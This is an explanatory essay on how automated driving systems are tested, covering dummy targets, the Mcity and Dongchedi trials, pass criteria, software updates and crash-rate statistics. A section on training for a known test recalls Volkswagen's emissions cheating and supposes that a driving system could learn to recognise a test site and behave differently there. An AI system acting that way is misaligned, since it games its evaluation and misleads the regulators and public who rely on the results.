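| Car and lighting at the crosswalk | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
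| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey suspected, but could not confirm, that the software detected separate bright segments instead of a human figure. They also warned that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design systems too narrowly.

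The Honda's earlier record partly supports that warning. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. But the car also failed to slow for a dummy in plain black clothing on an unlit road with low beams, so the reflective material was not its only problem. The study also covered only three cars, with at most three runs for each combination.

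Kidd and Spivey left open whether the strips would cause the same trouble on the fluorescent clothing that road workers wear. AAA tested four newer cars with a dummy in such clothing. The clothing did no harm in daylight, but at night the results ranged from better avoidance to complete failure. With the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Honda Accord avoided it in two runs out of five, slowed in a third and did nothing in the other two. With the dummy in fluorescent clothing, the Accord hit it at full speed all five times. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time in both types of clothing.

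The studies show that passing with one outfit doesn't guarantee passing with another, and a course for ADSs could easily include several. They don't show that robotaxis overlook road workers, because all of these cars had only driver assistance. An ADS with lidar, which supplies its own light, might do much better.

The surroundings are also simpler than a street. ANCAP keeps other objects at least five metres from the car's path and two metres from the dummy, except where a scenario needs them. It requires a plain background without shiny surfaces or anything shaped like a vehicle, and rules out overhead signs, strong shadows and driving towards the sun. These rules make results comparable between sites, but they remove many of the things that make a pedestrian hard to detect, some of which a mock town such as Mcity restores.

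Rain is harder to standardise. ASEAN NCAP specifies 3.5 mm an hour, an improvement on the Beijing draft, which gives no amount. But artificial rain at a given rate may not affect sensors as natural rain does. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes checking this by placing a standard dummy 20 metres from a lidar and comparing the number and strength of the laser points that return from it with measurements in real rain.

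### The Tesla and the Lincoln at Mcity

Liu and colleagues' two track demonstrations tested different parts of the driving task. The Tesla, running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5, had to detect physical targets itself. It passed ten cases, including at least one at each risk level in both scenarios, which shows that its cameras, software and brakes worked together in those cases.

Ten passes are weak evidence of reliability, however. In AAA's night tests, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 using its emergency braking, which is separate from Full Self-Driving, avoided the dummy in four runs but hit it at 14 km/h in the fifth, with the same set-up each time. A fault that appears in one run out of five has about an even chance of not appearing in three runs, the number of repeats in the full Michigan procedure.

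In the other demonstration, the team used augmented reality to test a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, among virtual cars on an empty track. A computer synchronised a simulation of Mcity's traffic with the track and its traffic lights. It also exchanged position data between the Lincoln and the virtual cars so that they could respond to each other. This method can stage heavy traffic without a fleet of robot platforms, and nobody gets hurt if the test car hits a virtual one.

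In one run, the Lincoln was crossing a junction on a green light when a virtual car ran the red light from the west. The Lincoln braked but still hit the virtual car, meaning the two would have occupied the same space. Liu and colleagues, who describe the trial again in their 2026 results, report various crashes over several laps, consistent with their simulations, but don't say how many.

The Lincoln carried lidar, radar and a camera, but it did not have to detect the virtual cars because the team supplied their true positions, as it had in simulation. The trial therefore tested how Autoware plans and how a real car, with real brakes, tyres and delays, carries out the plan. It could not have revealed a failure like those of the Honda and Mazda with reflective strips. The Tesla did have to detect its hazards, but they followed a script. City driving requires a car to detect road users that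 are also responding to it, and neither trial tested this.

### What scripted targets leave out

A dummy on a platform crosses in a straight line at a constant speed. ISO specifies that it face the direction of travel, so it never looks at the car. A real pedestrian might glance at the driver, take half a step, wait to see whether the car slows, and then cross or wave the car through. Testers can script a pause, as in the Beijing scenario where a cyclist stops in the middle of the lane, but the pause comes at the same point whether or not the car has yielded.

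This makes the test harder in one way, because a real person who sees a car coming too fast may stop or jump back, whereas the dummy keeps walking and the car has to prevent the collision alone. It also makes the test easier, because the dummy doesn't react to the car and is therefore more predictable than a person. An ADS could pass every scripted case even if it creeps forward at crosswalks and frightens people into waiting, or stops for anybody near the kerb without identifying who intends to cross.

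A dummy may also give the wrong cues. Software that judges from a person's head or posture whether they mean to cross gets little information from a dummy whose head never turns. If the vehicle brakes late for a dummy, the staging may be partly at fault, and testers would need to check the vehicle's internal data to find out.

### How realistic virtual traffic has to be

Virtual traffic can restore some of this interaction, because a simulated driver can wait, yield or push in in response to the test vehicle. The method is spreading. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), for example, describes a platform that combines more than ten kinds of virtual and physical elements and can test several vehicles together. The value of virtual traffic depends on the behaviour of the simulated people and the quality of the sensor input, which Liu and colleagues named as the main gaps between simulation and reality.

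To simulate driver behaviour, the Michigan team used standard formulas for following other cars and changing lanes, then gave each simulated driver a chance of temporarily overlooking other vehicles, signs or lights. They set those chances so that the simulated crashes matched Michigan's crash records. This makes the drivers' mistakes about as common as real ones. But it doesn't establish that the drivers respond realistically to an automated car that hesitates at a roundabout, because crash records contain little about the many encounters that people resolve without a crash.

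Pedestrians are harder still. *AETHER* (2026) describes a simulated testbed with traffic and pedestrians that react to the vehicle, and with matching camera and lidar views. The pedestrians' movements come partly from recorded traffic, but their readiness to yield is assumed, as is all of the cyclists' behaviour. Nobody has yet compared the testbed's traffic with real driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, counts 105 studies on the realism of perception and 50 on that of traffic, but only 12 on pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

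A vehicle that has to detect virtual objects for itself needs simulated sensor signals. The Mcity system can add virtual cars to the Lincoln's camera images, but a vehicle that also uses lidar and radar would need matching signals for those, or its sensors would give conflicting readings. Feeding the signals into a commercial car would also require the manufacturer's cooperation, which the Tesla trial did not need.

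Testing a real car on a track avoids some problems of pure simulation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that a sensor's mounting position and the vehicle's vibration can affect what the sensor detects, and that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not yet accurate enough to replace physical tests completely. The paper treats proving grounds as a supplement to long road trials.

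Researchers can measure how closely a virtual hazard matches a real one. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares camera images and lidar points from matching positions in virtual, mixed and real settings. On a track, the most useful check would be to run the same crossing with a soft target and with its virtual copy, and see whether the vehicle starts braking at the same distance. If it does across a range of cases, testers could use soft targets for a sample and virtual ones for the rest.

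Testers can't learn from either kind of target how a person would respond to the vehicle. One study in the *Reality Gap* survey put a real pedestrian inside a mixed-reality testbed, where the person could hesitate and move their eyes naturally. But people who know the car can't hit them may step out more boldly than they would on a street.

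## Setting the pass mark and keeping the test hard to prepare for

Once testers can stage a hazard reliably, they have to decide what counts as a pass. They can fail a vehicle for any collision, fail it only for collisions a competent human driver would have avoided, or give it a score. They also need to make sure a manufacturer can't pass by preparing its software for those hazards and little else.

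### No collision at all

The Driver Licensing Test has the strictest rule. Liu and colleagues failed a case if any of its three runs ended in a collision, a scenario if any of its cases failed, and the whole test if any scenario failed. In the 2025 simulations, Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios, so it failed the test. (One sentence of the paper gives the number as eight, but the abstract and the table of results both give six.) Autoware passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk but failed 26 of the 33 with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

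Under this rule, a vehicle that nearly passes a scenario gets the same result as one that fails most of its cases. Autoware passed 39 of the 46 cases in which a car drifted over from the next lane, but only 19 of the 74 in which another vehicle joined a roundabout, and both scenarios count as failures. Over the whole test it passed 499 of 723 cases, or 69%. A developer would want those figures, but for a licence the strict rule is easier to defend, because the researchers had already discarded the cases they considered impossible.

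The rule also does not take account of who is at fault. In several of the scenarios that Autoware failed, the other driver should have given way. Liu and colleagues argue that an ADS should still slow down for a driver who shows no sign of stopping, as a careful person would. The rule does not penalise slow reactions either, as long as the vehicle stops in time. At the crosswalk, Autoware took an average of 1.31 seconds to react, longer than 75% of human drivers take.

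Two sites could both require "no collisions" and set very different standards, because the strictness of the rule depends on the number of runs. A vehicle with a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing on each run would fail the full test of 2,169 runs about 89% of the time, but would get through ten runs, the number the Tesla did at Mcity, 99% of the time.

With a very capable vehicle, testers can have the opposite problem of struggling to create an emergency at all. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes this difficulty in Waymo's tests of its own ADS. Waymo used some of the hardest Euro NCAP and NHTSA track tests for driver assistance, and its vehicle touched no target in any run, even after the testers made the scenarios harder. In one test, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. The vehicle's sensors detected the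 dummy before the cars hid it, and the vehicle slowed down early, so the testers added two more parked vehicles and blocked the gaps underneath. In other tests, they added a taller vehicle to hide a cyclist and reduced the gap for a car cutting in from 7.5 metres to 3.

The manufacturer chose and ran these tests, but the results still confirm that an ADS can be cautious enough to prevent the staged emergency. The testers' changes made sense for examining emergency braking, but they also removed the benefit of that caution. A fair course would run the original version first, count early slowing as a success, and then run the harder version.

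### No collision that a competent driver would have avoided

If testers keep making a case harder, eventually no driver could avoid a crash, so they need a rule for which collisions to excuse. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets one for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, assessors can simulate a competent and careful human driver, and the regulation provides two models for doing so.

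| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| When the driver sees a risk in a cut-in | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, and a collision is less than 2 seconds away | The other car is moving across and the gap is below a calculated safe distance |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, then 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s², or 8.3 m/s² once the other car is fully in front | 6 m/s² |

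Suppose a vehicle is doing 60 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h moves into its lane, so the gap is closing at 5.6 metres per second. The driver in the first model closes 6.4 metres of the gap before starting to brake, another 2.9 metres in the 0.6 seconds it takes to reach full braking, and 0.7 metres more before the speeds match. That driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a collision. If an ADS hits the car after a cut-in at 12 metres, the collision counts as preventable. A collision after a cut-in at eight metres counts as unpreventable, although a system that began braking after half a second would have needed only 6.4 metres. The United Nations text states that an automated system may avoid some collisions that a person can't, and requires it to avoid any collision it safely can, but the models don't quantify that extra duty.

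The driver in the second model anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. The safe distance in metres is 0.75v + v²/8 − u²/14 + 4, where v is the speed of the vehicle behind and u the speed of the one in front, both in metres per second. In the same example this distance is about 42 metres, so the second driver starts slowing long before the first, who sees no danger until the gap is down to about 11 metres. However, the second driver never brakes as hard. The two models may therefore give different results on whether a particular collision was preventable, and assessors can use either as guidance.

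*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) calculates the probability that a skilled, attentive driver could not avoid a collision in a given type of scenario. It reports that the result depends strongly on how the model driver behaves, and suggests adjusting such models to match how real people drive in a simulator. Tests also assume different levels of tyre grip. The driver in the first UN model brakes harder than the Michigan team's limit for a dry road.

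Regulators could avoid these arguments by setting a maximum crash rate instead, but *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that it is difficult to prove a system meets such a target in its particular ODD. A driver model gives an answer for each test case, which is what a track test needs. The UN models would still need a lot of work before a city course could use them, because they cover only three motorway situations, none involving a pedestrian: a car cutting in, a car pulling aside to reveal an obstacle, and a car braking suddenly.

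Waymo's benchmark covers city driving. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, December 2022) describes how the company compares its ADS with a model driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the hazard. No real person drives like this all the time, because everyone looks away now and then. The simulation also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for the model driver and keeps whichever works best, whereas a person has to pick one.

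In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model driver took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury. That makes it a demanding benchmark, but the remaining 16% means that even this driver would fail some cases under a rule of no collisions.

Waymo does not require its ADS to match the model in every case. It groups scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and requires comparable or better results in each group. Good results with cars can't make up for poor ones with cyclists, though several good results can offset a bad one within the same group. This is reasonable for a company checking its own product. An outside authority that used the benchmark as a pass mark would have to specify the groups, the scenarios and the model, because parts of the model depend on expert judgement,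 as Kusano and colleagues acknowledge.

### Scores

Euro NCAP gives driver assistance two percentages and an overall grade. The first percentage measures how well the system works with the driver and makes clear how much help it is giving, and the second measures how well the car performs in an emergency. In Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), the Tesla Model S has 30% for the first and 94% for the second, the highest emergency score of the nine cars. The Volvo EX30 has 62% and 72%. Both are graded "Moderate", so a buyer who saw only the grade would not know that the two cars have quite different weaknesses.

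Scores suit driver assistance, where buyers want to compare cars and a person stays responsible. If a score is the pass mark for an ADS, good results elsewhere can make up for hitting a pedestrian. It would be better to fail an ADS for any collision that an agreed model driver avoids, and to publish a score for the harder cases, where the ADS could prove better than a person.

### The Dongchedi test

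Single attempts can make scores very misleading, as a large Chinese test showed in July 2025. Dongchedi, a car-information platform owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, tested 36 cars with driver assistance on closed public roads, with help from the state broadcaster CCTV. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that each car had one attempt at each of 15 scenarios, and that the average pass rate was 35.74%. The best performer, the Tesla Model X, passed five of the six highway scenarios and eight of the nine urban ones.

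The cars did not all face the same test. If all 36 cars had attempted all six highway scenarios, there would have been 216 runs, but ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) counts 183, with 44 passes. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* explains that some cars were too badly damaged to continue, including a Mercedes that broke its radar when it hit a dummy wild boar, and that Dongchedi entered only each brand's best performer in some of the harder scenarios. Only 26 cars took the urban test, for which ChinaEVHome counts 103 passes in 233 runs.

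A single attempt can't distinguish a car that always passes a scenario from one that passes half the time. If two identical cars each had an even chance of passing each of six scenarios, they would finish at least two passes apart about 39% of the time after one attempt at each. The highway results contain gaps of this size between related cars. The Aito M9 passed three of six and the M8 one of six, while the cheaper M7 passed two of five, including a night-time construction zone that the M9 had failed. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each failed one highway scenario, but not the same one. Electrek says the two Teslas may have had different software versions.

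Chance is a poor explanation for Tesla's lead on the highway, however. If the scenarios were equally hard, a car with the average pass rate of 24% would pass at least five of the six only about once in 260 attempts, yet both Teslas did so. The urban results also look less random. According to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*, cars with similar systems tended to behave alike, and two with Huawei's system came second and third. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that the Teslas did well in these highway scenarios, but weak evidence for the order of the cars in the middle of the ranking.

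The choice of scenarios also affected the ranking. Great Wall's Wey Lanshan was among the best cars on the highway but among the worst in the city. Avoiding a collision did not guarantee a pass. No car hit the broken-down vehicle on the roundabout, but Electrek lists that scenario among the Model 3's failures. In another roundabout scenario, the Model 3 avoided the other car by driving into a lane for bicycles and pedestrians, then did better on a second try. The second try seems to conflict with a rule of one attempt each.

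Carmakers raised few objections in public. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that HIMA, Huawei's alliance of car brands, declined to comment, and that NIO, XPeng and Li Auto had not responded. A manager at Voyah, which had no car in the test, said the test exposed industry-wide technical problems and called for mandatory national standards. Most criticism came from bloggers and other internet users, who complained that speeds and following distances varied between models, that some conditions were too extreme, and that testers had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Some also accused Dongchedi of favouring foreign brands, according to The East is Read's *Don't Fear Tesla's Lead*.

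Dongchedi replied that it had tested every car under standard conditions, and that the results applied only to the scenarios tested and were meant to educate the public, not to rank brands. The press ranked the brands anyway, and TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) put Tesla first and named the XPeng P7+ and BYD Han among the least reliable.

The complaint about speed and distance is fair if the testers set a higher speed for one car than for another. But driver assistance normally controls its own following distance, and Dongchedi's test driver often remarked that the cars were following too closely. If the systems set the gaps, the differences were part of their performance, and correcting them would have hidden a fault. Publishing the speed and gap for every run would have settled most of the argument.

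### Training for a known test

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded to the highway results by writing that Tesla was "adding training data from our world simulator and test tracks to achieve 6/6", according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China's Toughest Test Yet*. The Model X had driven into a construction zone and the Model 3 had hit the boar. Training to fix these failures is legitimate, and Tesla's customers would benefit if its cars learned to handle construction zones and animals in general. If the cars learned to handle only the test's construction layout and boar dummy, Tesla's score would rise without making the roads safer.

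A bad published result can lead a manufacturer to improve its cars. In 2024, Euro NCAP graded the driver assistance in BYD's ATTO 3 "Not Recommended", partly because it failed to respond properly to cars and motorcycles ahead. Euro NCAP's *BYD improves Assisted Driving system* (2025) announced that the latest cars had earned a "Good" and that BYD had improved earlier ones too. A better grade on the same kind of test can't show how much the system improved in situations the test doesn't cover. The improvement there may be small, since the Honda had trouble with reflective strips despite its good rating.

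A carmaker has deliberately cheated an official test before. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test, from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. Researchers from West Virginia University had already measured far higher emissions on the road.

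An ADS would have more ways to detect a test than a diesel engine's software. It tracks its location precisely, and it could learn to recognise a particular test site, a dummy on a platform or a street with hardly any traffic. It may also need a special map. For the test with the child dummy, Schnelle and colleagues removed a side road and a stop sign from the map and covered every sign on the track, because the vehicle would otherwise have slowed down for them. They warn that special maps make it possible to tamper with the results, and that even a map made in good faith may make a test unrepresentative. The Mcity and Dongchedi results contain no sign of deception, but neither test was designed to look for it.

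### Making the test less predictable

The simplest precaution is to choose the values at random shortly before the test. Developers would know that a pedestrian will cross, but not from where or how fast. Liu and colleagues go further in their simulated traffic, varying the other vehicles' starting positions and behaviour on every lap, partly to prevent manufacturers from gaming the test.

Drawing cases at random for each vehicle means that two vehicles no longer take the same test, and one may get an easier draw. Autoware, for example, failed seven of the 46 cases in which a car drifted over from the next lane. If a track had time for only five of those cases, chosen at random, Autoware would have a 42% chance of avoiding all seven that it fails. It would take 15 cases to bring that chance below 5%. Testers can reduce the unfairness by drawing the same number of cases from each risk level,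 or by making one secret draw and using it for every vehicle that season. The second option allows a direct comparison, but only until a manufacturer finds out which cases were drawn.

Holding back whole scenarios is a stronger check, because it tests whether a vehicle can handle situations its developers didn't know would be included. But outsiders can't judge whether a secret scenario is fair, and the suspicion that surrounded Dongchedi would be worse if nobody could see the test. Each scenario also has to be replaced once manufacturers know about it, so scores aren't comparable from one year to the next. Combining a fixed public part with a changing hidden part would keep some of the scores comparable. It would also help detect over-preparation, since a vehicle that does much better on the public part than on a hidden part of similar difficulty has probably been tuned to the test.

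If the manufacturer has to map the course beforehand, it learns the road layout, so the tester can hide only what the other road users will do. A closed section of ordinary road avoids part of this problem. Dongchedi used real roads because some driver-assistance features work only there, and such roads are also harder for software to identify as a test site. But a tester can't easily close the same highway each time a new model comes out.

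Unannounced tests would stop a manufacturer from supplying a specially prepared car or loading special software for the test. The Michigan method suits unannounced tests because testers could use it on any car on sale without the manufacturer's help. Robotaxis aren't on sale, so an authority would need the power to take one out of service without notice.

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to stage precisely, though. Schnelle and colleagues note that tests would be quicker and more repeatable if the ADS shared its planned movements with the testers, who could then start the dummy at the right moment. But a vehicle that sends this information to a test site could easily detect that it is being tested. An unannounced test also has to use whatever software version the car has that day, which may differ from the version in an otherwise identical car tested a week earlier.

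### Retesting after software updates

Software updates are a problem for any fixed certificate. Schnelle and colleagues observe that a remote update can disrupt a test campaign or invalidate the results of an earlier one. Retesting whenever the software changes, as the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute has requested, would address this but would be impractical on a track. At an illustrative ten minutes per run, the 2,169 runs of the Driver Licensing Test would take 361 hours, or about 45 eight-hour days, for each update.

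A tester could speed this up by adapting Waymo's method. Kusano and colleagues aim to finish the collision-avoidance tests within several weeks of choosing a new software version. They test mainly in simulation, often feeding the new software sensor data they recorded on a track. An independent tester could likewise rerun every case in simulation and repeat only a sample on the track. The manufacturer would have to hand over its software or let the tester supervise the simulation, so the test would be less independent than one that needs nothing from the company.

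Testers could save more time by retesting only after important updates, if they could tell which ones those were. UN Regulation 157 provides for an identification number for the software relevant to approval, and testers could record that number with each result. But it is hard to judge how important a change is when the software learned to drive from examples. Lu Guangquan, the academic Dongchedi interviewed, said that when such a system makes a mistake, nobody can trace it to a particular rule. For the same reason, a developer who adds training data about construction zones can't be sure that the car will respond to cyclists as it did before.

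Every retest should therefore include some old cases, even in areas that the manufacturer says it hasn't changed. A lower score on random cases alone would be weak evidence that an update had made the vehicle worse, because the cases might just have been harder. If the vehicle fails a case it had reliably passed, and the staging was the same, the update is the likely cause. Retests also need new cases, to check that an improvement isn't confined to the old ones. After Tesla's extra training, for instance, a useful retest would repeat the original boar and construction zone, then try a different animal and a different arrangement of barriers.

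## What a pass proves about crash rates

A vehicle that passes every run of a staged test may still have a failure rate above zero, but the number of runs limits how high that rate can plausibly be. If the vehicle fails a fraction p of the cases that the test could draw, its chance of passing n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations caused no deaths or complications.

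By this rule, 300 straight passes show with 95% confidence that a vehicle fails fewer than 1% of cases. With one failure, the same conclusion requires about 470 runs. The Tesla did ten runs at Mcity, which is too few for this rule, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate after ten straight passes. A car that failed one case in four would pass ten random cases in a row about once in 18 attempts.

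The limit applies only to cases sampled the way the test samples them. The Michigan team discards the trivial cases and concentrates on the high-risk ones, so a vehicle that fails 1% of its cases would probably fail a much smaller share of the crossings and cut-ins it meets on the street. Liu and colleagues say in the 2026 revision that they do not sample these cases to estimate a crash rate.

Testers have to multiply a failure rate by how often the vehicle meets the hazard to get a crash rate. Suppose a robotaxi meets a pedestrian stepping out, in a situation as hard as the test's, once every 1,000 miles. A failure rate of 1% would then mean ten crashes per million miles from this hazard alone. If the robotaxi meets one only every 100,000 miles, the same failure rate would mean one crash every ten million miles.

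A closed course is appealing because a team can stage a rare hazard far more often than a vehicle would meet it in traffic. At one encounter every 1,000 miles, a vehicle would have to drive a million miles in traffic to meet 1,000 such pedestrians. A track team could stage 1,000 crossings in about a month of eight-hour days, at ten minutes a run. But track tests can't show how often the hazard occurs in traffic, and the team would have to repeat the tests for every other hazard that can cause a crash.

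### Repeat runs of the same case

The 3/n rule assumes that each run is a new random draw, but the Michigan team runs the same case three times. A vehicle that brakes in time for a pedestrian 12 metres away will probably do so again, and the second success is almost no evidence that it would brake in time for one eight metres away.

Autoware's results show how little information repeating a test case can add. It was tested three times in each of 51 cases where an oncoming car drifted into its lane, and 109 of the 153 runs (71%) ended in a collision. If each run had independently had a 71% chance of a collision, about one case would have had no collisions and about 18 would have had three. The actual counts were 14 with none and at least 35 with three. After a standard correction for repeated measurements, the 153 runs provide about as much information as 53 independent runs, hardly more than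 the number of cases.

For the full Driver Licensing Test, the right n is therefore closer to the 723 cases than to the 2,169 runs. A vehicle that passed everything would have an upper limit of about 0.4%, not 0.14%. Even 0.4% is a rough guide, because the formula assumes randomly drawn cases and the team picked them systematically. The 95% confidence that Liu and colleagues attach to a passed scenario in 2026 doesn't come from this formula. The repeats are still useful because they can catch intermittent faults.

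### How many miles it takes on the road

Liu and colleagues take their human benchmark, 3.00 crashes per million miles, from Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. By the 3/n rule, an ADS would have to drive a million miles without a crash to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars could do that in a year at 10,000 miles each. The cars must also meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers, as Thomas (2016) noted in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list. A million miles in dry daylight would not show that an ADS matches the crash rate of people who also drive at night and on ice.

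Deaths are much rarer than crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to establish three things at 95% confidence.

| What the driving has to establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
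|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. In 2025, Liu and McGuire cited 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving, which is less than a tenth of 275 million, the smallest figure for deaths.

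The 275 million miles comes from applying the 3/n rule to a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 8.8 billion is much larger because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of deaths observed, and a 20% margin requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96. The 11 billion gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For a 50% chance, 5 billion miles would be enough.

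Kalra and Paddock deliberately chose assumptions that kept the required mileage low. They treated the human death rate as exactly known and fixed, although it had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Their formulas also assume that every mile is equally risky and that the vehicle never changes, so it is unclear whether miles driven before a software update still count. The benchmark covers all US roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, because Kalra and Paddock had in mind a car that can drive wherever a person can. A robotaxi confined to city streets would need a different benchmark.

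The website Driverless Future argued that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the 275 million miles to 291 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and two car-industry models had used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection doesn't apply to the 275 million, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. Their figure of 5 billion miles does use the normal distribution, but a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance, and they considered the approximation acceptable for more than 30 deaths.

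Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". They still considered road driving essential for developing and evaluating autonomous vehicles, but recommended supplementing it with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. They doubted that even these extra methods could conclusively establish whether the vehicles were safe before the public started using them.

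### Making rare events common

Moving the miles into a simulator doesn't solve the problem by itself, because realistic simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that ordinary sampling needs ten million samples to estimate a probability of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 1%. Importance sampling, which the Mcity ABC Test also uses, gets round this by staging the rare event more often and giving each run x a weight:

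weight(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of that run in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose that on 1 in 10,000 trips through a junction, a driver on the cross street runs the red light. The testers make this happen on 1 trip in 10, so each resulting crash has a weight of (1/10,000) ÷ (1/10), or 1/1,000. If there are 20 such crashes in 1,000 trips, the weights add up to 20/1,000, and dividing by the 1,000 trips gives an estimate of 2 crashes in 100,000 trips. A direct calculation gives the same result. The vehicle met about 100 red-light runners and hit 20, and a 20% chance of a crash on 1 trip in 10,000 is 2 in 100,000.

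In natural traffic, the testers would have needed about a million trips to see 20 crashes. The test took fewer trips, but with only 20 crashes, the 95% range for the estimated crash rate still runs from about 1 to 3 per 100,000 trips.

The method works well only if testers make the right events more frequent. In the same example, the trips without a red-light runner each have a weight of about 1.1 because they are slightly rarer in the test than in natural traffic. If the vehicle crashed on one of those trips, perhaps because it misjudged a parked lorry, that crash would add about 110 in 100,000 to the estimate, far more than the 2 in 100,000 from red lights. If by chance no such crash occurred in the 1,000 trips, the testers would report a low rate and have no sign that anything was missing. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the choice of test probabilities as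 the critical part of the method.

City traffic makes that choice difficult because dozens of drivers each make a new decision every moment, and the weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If testers alter many of them, the product can vary enormously from run to run, and a few runs dominate the result. The 2022 paper notes that earlier studies had mostly dealt with simple problems such as one car following another. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes the combination of many variables and very few dangerous events as a basic obstacle for the whole field.

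Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), of the Michigan group, found in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that adding occasional dangerous manoeuvres to otherwise natural traffic could greatly reduce the miles needed to estimate a crash rate, without biasing the estimate. At each moment, the program scores every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make by multiplying the probability that a real driver would make it by the probability that it would cause a crash. It then makes the most dangerous vehicle more likely to make a high-scoring manoeuvre and leaves the others unchanged. To correct for this, each test result is weighted by the ratio of each manoeuvre's natural probability to its probability in the test, multiplied across all decisions. The ratio is 1 for an unaltered decision, so only a few moments affect the weight.

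*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a better way to train the hostile vehicles when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Most moments of driving contain nothing dangerous, and a neural network learns very little from them, so the researchers trained the networks only on safety-critical data (Michigan Engineering, 2023). In trials with a real vehicle among simulated ones, this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

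### The Driving Intelligence Test

The Driving Intelligence Test applies this method to whole laps of a simulated Mcity, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Liu and colleagues multiplied the natural probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a maximum of 0.1 at junctions and 0.01 elsewhere. An event with a natural probability of 1 in 10,000, like the red-light runner above, would reach the maximum at a junction, giving it a weight of 1/1,000. The maximum is lower elsewhere because most real collisions happen at junctions and they wanted a balanced mix.

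Autoware drove about 3,500 laps over 936 hours of computing. Each lap ended when Autoware finished the route or crashed. After weighting, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or about one crash every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The crashes included head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions. The same program had passed 69% of its cases in the Driver Licensing Test, but nobody could have estimated its crash rate from that score.

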